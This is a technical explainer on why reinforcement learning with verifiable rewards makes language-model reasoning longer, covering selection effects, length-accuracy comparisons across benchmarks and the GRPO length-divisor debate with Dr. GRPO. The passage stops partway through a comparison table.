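Greedy answers switch from short to long when $p$ rises above one-third. A long answer begins with the first input number, because that is the first running product. A short answer begins with the final product, and a model that has not learned parity gives its two possible values equal probability. The first input number is therefore the most probable first token whenever the data contain any long answers.

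After that token, the model either stops or continues. It continues if the answer is long, which has probability $p$. It stops if the answer is short and its guess equals the first input number, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Continuing is more probable when $p > (1-p)/2$, or $p > 1/3$. The transformers in the experiments switched at about the same point.

STaR crosses this threshold in one round when it starts from 25%. By the same formula, it takes four rounds from 5% and six from 1%. The greedy response stays at one token until the threshold and then jumps to 50, so a gradual change in probabilities can cause a sudden change in a length curve.

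#### The two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues proved these results for a simpler model made of linear predictors, one or two for each position in the answer. The first theorem covers next-token training. Informally, after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, the model writes a long, correct answer with probability close to $p$ and a short, correct one with probability close to $(1-p)/2$. Its greedy answers are no better than chance if $p$ is below one-third and perfect if it is above.

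The second theorem covers STaR with a reward that checks every token of the answer. If the share of long answers starts below one-third, it closely follows the formula above. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, every greedy answer is long and correct. The procedure remains efficient unless long demonstrations are exponentially rare in the number of inputs. The number of rounds is logarithmic because the odds double, which depends on retraining the model fully on its right answers in each round. The slow case in Chen and colleagues' analysis instead assumes ordinary gradient steps, which favour options that are already common.

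#### Ruling out other causes

The parity experiments with STaR are a strong test of the selection argument because STaR never trains on wrong answers, so penalties for failed attempts cannot lengthen its responses. Its loss, as Tsilivis and colleagues define it, also sums over the tokens of each response without dividing by length. Models trained with STaR still switched to long answers, as did those trained with REINFORCE and GRPO. The exception was STaR with a high sampling temperature, which makes sampling more random, and a reward for the final answer alone, where training was unstable.

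The team also added a medium-length demonstration that skips every other running product, using 15 inputs. When reinforcement learning began before the model could solve problems this way, the model ended up writing almost only long answers. When it began after the model had mastered the medium form, the trained model used both forms and got every answer right. The covariance identity predicts that selection stops favouring longer answers once medium and long answers are equally accurate. Adding a length penalty gave accurate, shorter answers from the later starting point but made training fail from the earlier one.

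Responses sometimes grew when GRPO started too early, even though the model never became accurate, which fits this explanation less well. A small advantage for long answers could be enough to select them before they are reliable, but GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, which may have contributed.

The other result comes from an experiment in which the team gave each step of the long demonstrations a 10% chance of being wrong, with every error carried forward. The final answers were then right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Some combinations of algorithm and sampling temperature nevertheless produced accurate models. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Lower temperatures may help, because choosing the most probable token more often would remove many of the errors that the model had copied.

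### Multiplication and word problems

A small transformer can compute parity in one step, so parity does not test problems that require many calculations, each depending on earlier ones. To test such problems, Tsilivis and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to multiply numbers. The long demonstrations showed every step of the school method, and the short ones gave only the product. A short answer that guesses the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion attempts, so almost every right answer is long.

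When 25% of the demonstrations were long, the models trained on five-digit numbers had a greedy accuracy close to zero after next-token training. GRPO then quickly raised both accuracy and length, provided the model had already begun to get some answers right. In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and 10% long demonstrations, none of the three models learned the long method during next-token training. Reinforcement learning then failed too, because there were no right answers to select.

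The experiment closest to ordinary RLVR used Llama 3.2 3B, a base model from Meta, and GSM8K. The team fine-tuned the model on half of the training problems, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of the examples, and then applied GRPO to the other half. They also fine-tuned a comparison model with worked solutions in every example. Fine-tuning on the 5% mixture alone never matched the comparison model's accuracy. GRPO matched it quickly, even when it started after a single pass through the fine-tuning data, while responses grew longer and came to resemble the worked solutions.

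Selection did not favour length on every problem. The paper shows 32 responses to one question from the first step of GRPO, and only one of them is right. That response consists of the words "could not solve the problem" followed by the correct number, with no calculation. The only response with extended working is wrong and receives a reward of zero. That group on its own would have pushed the model toward shorter answers, so the growth must have come from the net effect across many problems.

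Changing the share of worked solutions tests whether selection needs long answers to start from:

- With 1% worked solutions, length and accuracy rose together from almost all starting points. In the two runs where length did not grow, accuracy levelled off at a low value.
- With no worked solutions, training succeeded from only two starting points, and responses did not get longer in either of them.

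These results support the idea that growth depends on long answers already being available. The loss function may also have contributed, because all the Llama runs used GRPO, which divides by response length. Accuracy on GSM8K can also improve without longer responses, as it did in two of the runs.

### How far the explanation reaches

The theory assumes that the training data already contain correct long solutions, even if they are rare. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this a natural assumption for internet-scale data. Liu and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before reinforcement learning is consistent with this assumption. The parity task also has an unusually sharp contrast between long answers, which are nearly always right, and short ones, which are right about half the time. In ordinary mathematics, answer lengths vary continuously, and an answer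 may be long because the model is failing to find a solution.

A common explanation for longer reasoning is that some problems need more sequential steps than a transformer can carry out while producing a single token. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that this explains why length helps, but not how training produces it. Selection explains how training makes answers longer. It operates in the parity task even though the network has the capacity to solve the task with a short answer, because the long method is much easier to learn.

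In the Llama experiment, accuracy and response length kept increasing after GRPO had matched the comparison model, and by the end the responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues say that this later phase differs from the situations they had analysed, and suggest that the model was drawing on its original pretraining data. Selection could still have favoured longer kinds of solution from pretraining, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the team did not control how many such solutions the pretraining data contained.

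DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth from hundreds of tokens to thousands resembles this later phase more than the controlled one. Selection could explain all of that growth only if longer answers to the same problem remained right more often than shorter ones at each stage, including after the average length had reached several thousand tokens.

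## Are longer answers to the same problem more often right?

Selection lengthens responses only if the longer answers to a problem succeed more often than the shorter ones. In the parity and multiplication tasks, the researchers built that advantage into the training data. In most measurements of finished models on ordinary mathematics, however, wrong answers are longer than right ones. Part of that gap comes from comparing answers to different problems, but in most models wrong answers are still longer when researchers compare answers to the same problem.

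### Right and wrong answers across a whole benchmark

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, compared the average lengths of right and wrong answers from four models on MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024 (30 harder ones) and MMLU-STEM (exam questions in science and mathematics). The two R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses, while the other two usually write short solutions. The table gives lengths in tokens.

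| Model | MATH500, right | MATH500, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | MMLU-STEM, right | MMLU-STEM, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 | 1,577 | 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 | 818 | 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 | 382 | 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 | 383 | 406 |

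Wrong answers are longer in all twelve comparisons, from 6% longer to more than three times as long. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also reports longer wrong answers for Qwen3-8B on three datasets. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not require long responses and attribute the growth in length to training on failed attempts.

Averages can hide a nonlinear relationship between length and accuracy, so Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, grouped answers by length. They sampled three answers to each of 150 MATH-500 problems from each of four reasoning models, then divided each model's 450 answers into ten equal groups from shortest to longest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group.

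| Model | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 84 | 80 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled model have by far their lowest accuracy on their longest answers. QwQ's accuracy falls less, and Qwen3's recovers in the last group. Each group holds only 45 answers, so one answer changes a group's accuracy by about two percentage points, and small rises and falls mean little. Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long answer from DeepSeek-R1 indicates difficulty with the problem, while QwQ and Qwen3 routinely write long answers. The limit of 8,192 tokens per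 answer may also have lowered accuracy on the longest answers, because an answer that is cut off usually gets no credit.

### How difficulty alone can produce the gap

Hard problems take more tokens and produce more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers two test problems many times each. Its answers to the easy problem are all 3,000 tokens long and 95% are right, while its answers to the hard one are all 12,000 tokens long and 5% are right. Because all answers to the same problem have the same length, the covariance between length and correctness is zero for each problem, and selection would leave both lengths unchanged.

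Pooling the answers still creates a large gap in length between right and wrong ones. Of every 100 right answers, 95 come from the easy problem, so right answers average 3,450 tokens. Wrong answers come mostly from the hard problem and average 11,550. These averages are close to the 3,518 and 11,519 tokens that Fatemi and colleagues measured for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500.

That model got 83% of its answers right, compared with 50% in the example, but changing the mix of problems in the example can match that accuracy. Suppose 85% of the problems are easy, with answers that take 3,400 tokens and are right 97% of the time, while answers to the rest take 13,000 tokens and are right 5% of the time. Accuracy is then 83%, and right answers average about 3,490 tokens, compared with about 11,540 for wrong ones.

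Difficulty clearly affects length in the real data too. The same model's right answers are more than twice as long on AIME 2024 as on MATH500. The figures for the ten length groups are also confounded by difficulty, because hard problems probably supply most of the longest answers. Zhai and colleagues also split the problems by their five official difficulty levels and still found the steepest decline in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled model. Problems at one level still differ in difficulty, so the split removes only part of the confound. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers were typically shorter within each difficulty group, although harder groups took more tokens overall. This comparison has the same limitation, since problems within a group can still differ in difficulty.

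### Comparing answers to the same problem

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled statistically for differences between problems. They drew 16 answers per question from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Qwen3 models. The questions were 300 American competition problems, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each answer, they subtracted the average length of answers to that question from the answer's length, and the question's success rate from the answer's score of 1 or 0. They then correlated the two differences across all questions.

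This correlation has the sign that matters for selection. With equal numbers of answers per question, the covariance of the remainders is the average of the separate covariances for the $Q$ questions:

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{Cov}_q(L, r)$$

Under the covariance identity, the sign of this average shows whether selection would raise or lower the model's average length on these questions. Feng and colleagues dropped questions that a model always or never answered correctly, which are also the questions that give GRPO no signal.

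For most of the models, on both sets of questions, shorter answers to the same question were more often right. This pattern was most consistent on the three hardest levels of competition problems. On easier problems the results were mixed, and a few of the DeepSeek models sometimes did better with longer answers. Models make few mistakes on easy problems, so those levels provide less data for detecting a correlation between length and correctness.

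This pattern counts against the idea that extra length helps mainly on hard problems, which would be a natural defence of selection. If that were true of these models, the correlation between length and correctness should have become positive as the problems got harder.

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled far more answers per problem (128), so they could plot accuracy against length for individual problems. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a 2023 American competition and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model with extensive RLVR training, on AIME 2025. For both models, accuracy fell as answers got longer, across the whole test and within single problems of varying difficulty.

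The direction can still differ between problems. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a count of the AIME 2025 problems to which a model gave both right and wrong answers. On 72% of them, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. Selection could therefore lengthen answers to some of the remaining 28%, even if it shortened answers on average.

Comparing the shortest and longest answers to each problem also controls for difficulty, because every problem counts equally on both sides. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that choosing the shortest answer was more accurate than choosing the longest for most models, by 7 to 11 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond. In one comparison, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the shortest answers were right 67% of the time and the longest 37%. The longest of several answers is the most likely to have hit a token limit,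 which would exaggerate the difference.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that the shortest sampled answer was right on over 60% of questions for every model and dataset tested. This is weak evidence about how length affects accuracy, because a model that is right 80% of the time at every length would also exceed 60%. The paper's finding that right answers were concentrated among the short and moderately long samples for each question is more informative, and suggests that answers can be too short as well as too long.

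### Why the long answers fail

Wang and colleagues read long and short answers to the same problem and found that the long ones usually contained an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach or overanalysing the problem's assumptions. The model then wrote a great deal without recovering.

One experiment tested whether the opening of a wrong answer harms what follows, by cutting wrong answers off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and letting the model continue from there. If the opening did no harm, the continuations should succeed as often as fresh attempts at the problem. They often did much worse, and accuracy fell further as the model was given more of the wrong answer. For most wrong answers, the first 20% alone lowered accuracy substantially. An early mistake can thus make an answer both long and wrong.

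Wang and colleagues took the openings only from wrong answers, so the test selects for bad starts. It shows that models recover poorly from them, but not how common bad starts are or how much a typical opening affects the result.

Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They had a language model convert each answer into a graph of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned lines of reasoning. In all ten models, the share of abandoned steps predicted failure more reliably than length did. To test for a causal effect, they removed abandoned branches from wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that abandoned reasoning continues to mislead a model after it backtracks.

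If dead ends are the problem, wordiness by itself should do little harm. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this with pairs of answers that followed the same plan. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired a shorter answer with one at least 1.5 times as long. A language model checked that the plans matched, with the numbers in both answers masked. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, and neither was artificially padded or rewritten.

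In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. In the matched pairs, the correlation was about zero. Pairing holds both the problem and the plan constant, so both may have contributed to the change.

On MATH-500, the longer answers' advantage depended on the kind of model:

| Models | Accuracy of longer minus shorter answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
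| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| 5 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| 5 models without reasoning training | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, longer answers helped some of the models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 for Qwen3-0.6B with its thinking mode off. They also helped the R1-Distill models. Wang and Reid had another model, which wasn't told which answer was right, label the extra text. In the R1-Distill models, successful longer answers contained more checking and more substitution of results back into the problem. Restating or elaborating made no difference in any model family.

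These results explain the negative correlation, but they do not rescue selection as an explanation for growth. Selection responds to any association between length and success, whatever causes it. For one problem, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,r) = \underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{Cov}(L,r \mid \text{plan})}}_{\text{wording within a plan}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar L_{\text{plan}},\, \bar r_{\text{plan}}\big)}_{\text{choice of plan}}$$

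The matched pairs suggest that the first part is close to zero in most reasoning models. If so, any negative covariance on a given problem must come from the second part, because plans that take longer fail more often. Training that favours successful plans would still shorten the answers.

### A longer-writing model can still be more accurate

The comparisons so far are between answers from the same model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* addresses a separate question by comparing models trained to write at different lengths. It starts with three models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. The first was trained in separate runs with two losses without a length penalty, GRPO's sequence-mean loss and DAPO's token-mean loss, and with three methods that favour shorter right answers or penalize length. The other two were trained with only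 the token-mean loss and one length penalty, at several strengths.

Accuracy peaked at middle lengths most clearly for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best penalized version reached 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalized version reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. For the distilled model, the peak remained when each run had the same computing time, so training on too little text does not alone explain the short-answer models' lower accuracy. The peak also remained when the evaluation limit rose from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most answers that overran the first limit also overran the second, so the long-answer models did not just need more room to finish.

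In some of these runs, the most common answer improved while accuracy fell. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, giving the right answer four times and the same wrong number six times. Its most common answer is wrong. A model that writes longer answers might give the right answer three times and seven different wrong ones. Its most common answer is right, although its accuracy is 30% instead of 40%.

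AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, was an exception. Accuracy on it rose with length across nearly the whole range for the two Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Longer answers therefore went with better results on hard problems when the comparison was between models, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that shorter answers to hard problems do better.

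A model's right answers can be shorter on average than its wrong ones, even if a model that writes longer responses is more accurate. Suppose each attempt within a response takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time, and the model stops when it recognizes a correct result or after five failures. It solves the problem 67% of the time. Right answers average about 2,560 tokens and wrong ones always take 5,000, so the covariance between length and correctness is negative. A second model that makes up to ten attempts solves the problem 89% of the time, and its average response is about 4,460 tokens, compared with 3,360 for the first. Its right answers are also shorter on average than its wrong ones.

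Zhai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a mathematical model in which a problem requires a certain number of successful steps, each attempted step has a fixed chance of success, and the reward ignores length. In this model, no policy with a finite average length is optimal, because it always leaves some chance of stopping too early. The theorem describes the best possible policy, not how training approaches it. It also assumes that further attempts never undo progress, which conflicts with the evidence that dead ends mislead models and that accuracy often falls when responses get very long.

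### What a negative covariance predicts for training

If a model's longer answers are more often wrong, then by the covariance identity further training should shorten its answers. Selection can therefore explain growth only while the covariance between length and correctness is positive. A clearly negative covariance in a model already trained with RLVR, such as DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, suggests that something besides selection helped lengthen its answers, or that the identity describes its training poorly.

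The example with repeated attempts shows how the identity can fail. The identity assumes that training can raise the probability of any successful response, including the lucky ones that succeed at the first attempt. If the model learned to make each attempt succeed 50% of the time, its average response would shrink from 3,360 tokens to about 1,940. But if training can change only the decision to give up, and can't improve the attempts, responses get longer despite the negative covariance. Giving up earns no reward, while another attempt has a 20% chance of success, so an update that follows the success rate makes giving up less likely. A negative covariance measured on a finished model is therefore evidence against selection among existing answers, but it doesn't rule out that training lengthens responses because further attempts can succeed.

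Selection could also still explain earlier growth. Before RLVR, a base model may often guess or skip steps, so its worked solutions could be right more often than its short answers. The gains on GSM8K for the models without reasoning training fit this explanation, but they come from pairs with the same plan, so they don't compare guessing with working through a problem. Feng and colleagues tested only finished reasoning models, and Wang and colleagues tested one instruction-tuned model and one with RLVR training. Neither study tracked the covariance from a base model through a training run.

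*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports the closest measurement during training, a comparison of the average lengths of right and wrong answers. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and GRPO's sequence-mean loss, right answers were much shorter on average than wrong ones, as in the earlier *Residual Advantage* run. Both comparisons pool answers to different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap.

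The problem being answered probably has less influence on length in Qwen3-1.7B-Base than in the finished models. In the first ten steps of a run with a token-mean loss, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same problem was 110% of their mean. The standard deviation of average length across problems was 45% of the mean. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the two figures were 45% and 50%. Most of the base model's variation in length was within problems, where selection can act on it, but the difference in length between right and wrong answers to the same problem remains unknown.

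*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. It derives the same condition for growth under GRPO as the covariance identity, by adding up the advantages of the tokens that continue a response and subtracting those of the stop tokens. In the paper's GRPO run on mathematics problems, Phi-4-mini-Instruct's responses gradually got longer. The run used a token-mean loss, so division by each response's length cannot explain the growth. By the derived condition, right answers should have been longer than wrong ones in the groups that drove the growth, but the paper reports only the average length of all responses.

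Checking this requires no extra sampling, because GRPO already draws and scores a group of answers to each problem. For each group that contains both right and wrong answers, developers would need to log the average length of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, starting from the first training step and keeping easy and hard problems separate. If selection causes the growth, the average of these differences, weighted by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, should be positive while responses grow and approach zero as growth stops.

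## Dividing the loss by response length

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division of the loss by response length makes wrong answers longer, and that this may explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses. Responses could grow this way even if longer answers were not right more often.

### The weight on each token

For a group of $G$ responses to one problem, GRPO maximizes the group's average of $J_i$, which for response $i$ is

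$$J_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Dividing by $T_i$ makes this a sequence-mean loss.

At the start of each round every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient is then

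$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

Each token's weight is the advantage divided by the response's length. In the plain update it is the advantage alone.

Suppose a model gets four of eight attempts right, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table compares the weights under GRPO's loss with those under a loss that divides every response by a constant 1,000.

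| Response | Weight per token, sequence-mean loss | Weight per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Under the sequence-mean loss, each token of the short wrong answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers faster, and the wrong answers that remain are longer. The short right answer likewise gets ten times the reinforcement per token, so right answers should become shorter. Liu and colleagues call this a response-level length bias.

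Dividing the loss by a constant changes only the size of the step, but dividing it by each response's own length has the same effect as changing the reward. If the model's success rate on a problem is $p$ and a response has $T$ tokens, then, leaving out the scaling by the standard deviation, the update matches a plain update in which a right answer gets a reward of $(1-p)/T$ and a wrong one gets $-p/T$. At a success rate of 50%, a wrong answer gets −0.005 if it has 100 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 1,000, so the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer.

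The division also makes the baseline depend on the response being scored, which it must not do. The amount subtracted becomes the group's average reward divided by that response's length, $T$. Liu and colleagues derive the gradient of the success rate from first principles and find no length divisor in it.

### From token weights to average length

The covariance identity shows what these weights do to average length. Replace the advantage $A$ with $A/L$, where $L$ is the response's length, and subtract the average of $A/L$ so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Advantages average zero, so

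$$\frac{d\bar L}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(L,\frac{A}{L}\right)=\bar A-\bar L\;\overline{\left(\frac{A}{L}\right)}=-\bar L\;\overline{\left(\frac{A}{L}\right)}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, and again without the scaling, this becomes

$$\frac{d\bar L}{dt}=\bar L\;p(1-p)\left[\overline{\left(\frac{1}{L}\right)}_{\text{wrong}}-\overline{\left(\frac{1}{L}\right)}_{\text{right}}\right]$$

The simplified model with a constant stop probability $h$ gives the same result multiplied by $1-h$, which is close to 1 unless responses are very short.

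With the plain update, the change in response length depends on how the average lengths of right and wrong answers compare. With the sequence-mean loss, it depends on how their average reciprocal lengths compare. The shortest answers mostly determine those averages, so responses grow if the wrong answers include many very short ones.

The two losses can therefore move length in opposite directions. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are right, and each right answer has 500 tokens. Half of the wrong answers have 100 tokens and the other half have 1,500, so wrong answers average 800. The plain update shortens responses because right answers are shorter on average. But the sequence-mean loss lengthens them because the average reciprocal of length is higher for wrong answers (0.0053) than for right ones (0.002).

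A base model that often guesses could produce this pattern early in training. But if every wrong answer is longer than every right one, both losses shorten the average response. Division by length is therefore a more plausible cause of growth early in training than after the model's wrong answers have become very long.

### Does the effect cancel out?

Fatemi and colleagues object that "both the numerator and the denominator grow" as a response gets longer. The sum over tokens has more terms, which offsets the larger divisor, so a wrong answer's total penalty does not shrink merely because it is longer. In the example above, the 100-token wrong answer has a total weight of 100 × −0.01 = −1, and the 1,000-token one has 1,000 × −0.001 = −1.

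This is correct, but equal totals do not have equal effects on length. In the model with a constant stop probability $h$, penalizing a response of $T$ tokens changes the stop token's logit in proportion to $-(1-hT)$, which already sums over every token. Suppose responses average 550 tokens, so $h$ is 1/550. Under the plain update, the 100-token wrong answer lowers the logit by 0.82 and the 1,000-token one raises it by 0.82, so the changes cancel. Dividing each change by the response's length gives a decrease of 0.0082 and an increase of only 0.00082, so stopping becomes less likely and responses get longer.

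Fatemi and colleagues agree with much of the conclusion. They prove that when two right answers have the same advantage and otherwise similar conditions, the first token of the shorter one gets the stronger update. The proof depends on the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from dividing the loss by response length. For wrong answers, they argue that a negative advantage makes the stop token less probable. That argument would apply with any positive divisor, so it supports a different explanation, that responses grow because failure is penalized.

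*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* agrees that the division favours short right answers and long wrong ones, but considers the effect on GRPO small because the updates from right and wrong answers are generally balanced and may offset each other.

Adding two right answers to the example shows how this can happen. They are also 100 and 1,000 tokens long, but their advantages are +1 instead of −1.

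| Response | Change in the stop token's logit |
|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0082 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | +0.0008 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0082 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | −0.0008 |
| Sum | 0 |

The wrong answers lengthen responses by as much as the right ones shorten them, so the two effects cancel. Because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, this happens at any success rate, as long as right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths. In this model, accuracy therefore has no effect on response length unless right and wrong answers differ in length, although the same paper suggests that low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them.

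However, average length can initially stay constant while right answers get shorter and wrong answers get longer. The same four weights have this effect if the model can change the probability of each response separately. Real models fall somewhere in between, because they can only partly predict, while writing, whether an answer will be right. The length of wrong answers on a fixed set of problems is therefore a better test of the divisor's effect than average length.

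### The same divisor in PPO code

Runs that used PPO may also have this bias. The published formula for PPO sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues examined five open-source codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and report that the PPO code in all of them divides the loss by response length. This mismatch between formula and code existed before GRPO was published.

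They suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of a fixed length. Averaging over a sequence then divides the loss by a constant, which keeps the numbers stable. In reinforcement learning, the same averaging divides by the length of the response, which varies.

SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had both reported that responses grew with PPO, which suggested that the growth did not depend on GRPO. If their code divided the loss by response length, those runs do not rule out the division as a cause. Runs with a token-mean loss, such as those in SimpleRL-Zoo and *Magistral*, are better evidence that responses can grow without it.

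### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation with Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides the loss by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by response length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is a standard policy gradient with a group baseline. For a group of $G$ responses, multiplying its advantages by $G/(G-1)$ gives those of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an older method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

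They used each algorithm to train the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set. They then tested the trained models on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

Under both algorithms, responses at first grew along with the reward. Later, when the reward was improving only slowly, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On the five benchmarks, wrong answers were also much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, as the explanation predicts.

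Dr. GRPO's loss does not divide by response length, so something else must cause the early growth in its responses, possibly selection. In this experiment, dividing by length could have contributed only to the additional growth under GRPO.

The second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, which was weak at mathematics. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised its average score on the five benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. Liu and colleagues then pretrained the model further on mathematical text and on questions joined to their answers. After this pretraining, Dr. GRPO raised its average score from 0.1% to 20.7%.

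"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Llama. GRPO produced the familiar pattern of accuracy and length rising together, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented the increase in length. The paper warns that a researcher who had run only GRPO might have concluded that extra mathematical pretraining enables Llama to develop long reasoning.

A model trained without the two divisions still learned to solve harder problems. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%, with a limit of 3,000 tokens at evaluation.

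#### Two changes at once

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length divisor. This second change alters how much each problem counts in the update, and because answer lengths vary by problem, it could account for some of the difference in length. A third run that changes only the length divisor would separate the two effects.

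*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* includes such a run, but compares the variants on accuracy, not length. Each variant was trained on grade-school word problems for 80 steps, with two random seeds. One variant replaced only the length divisor with a constant, another was Dr. GRPO, and two more changed the advantages in other ways. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across the four variants, and the two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than the standard version, but by no more than the difference between seeds.

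Responses were also short in this experiment. In a longer run with the standard loss, they grew from about 107 tokens to between 126 and 136 over 200 steps, while accuracy more than doubled. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence about what the divisor does when responses reach thousands of tokens.

The algorithms also differ in the size of their updates. Fatemi and colleagues calculate that dropping the standard deviation can shrink the advantage almost threefold in a group of eight, while removing the length divisor without replacing it can make the loss thousands of times larger. Dividing by a constant instead avoids most of that increase. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* points out that Adam, a common optimizer, takes the same step if the whole gradient is multiplied by a constant.

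Adam does not fully remove the difference, however, because the factor changes during training. When a response doubles in length, its total weight doubles under a constant divisor, because each token keeps the same weight, but stays the same under the sequence-mean loss. The two algorithms therefore divide their updates differently between problems with long and short answers, and between answers to the same problem.

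Other experiments also suggest that the divisor may not account for the whole difference. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, for example, removing the same division from a related algorithm made responses longer.

### Training without wrong answers

If the divisor lengthens responses through wrong answers, growth should stop when training leaves those answers out. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested this on the Countdown puzzle. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways:

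- GRPO, with its usual advantages.
- Filtered-ISFT+, which samples answers from the current model and makes only the right ones more probable.
- Filtered-ISFT+−, which also makes the wrong ones less probable, with a constant weight of 0.5 on each kind.

All three drew five answers per question and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Samineni and colleagues measured the lengths of right and wrong answers separately on test puzzles throughout training.

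| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Slightly longer | Shorter at first, then much longer | 71.4% |
| Filtered-ISFT+− | Slightly longer | Shorter at first, then much longer | 65.9% |
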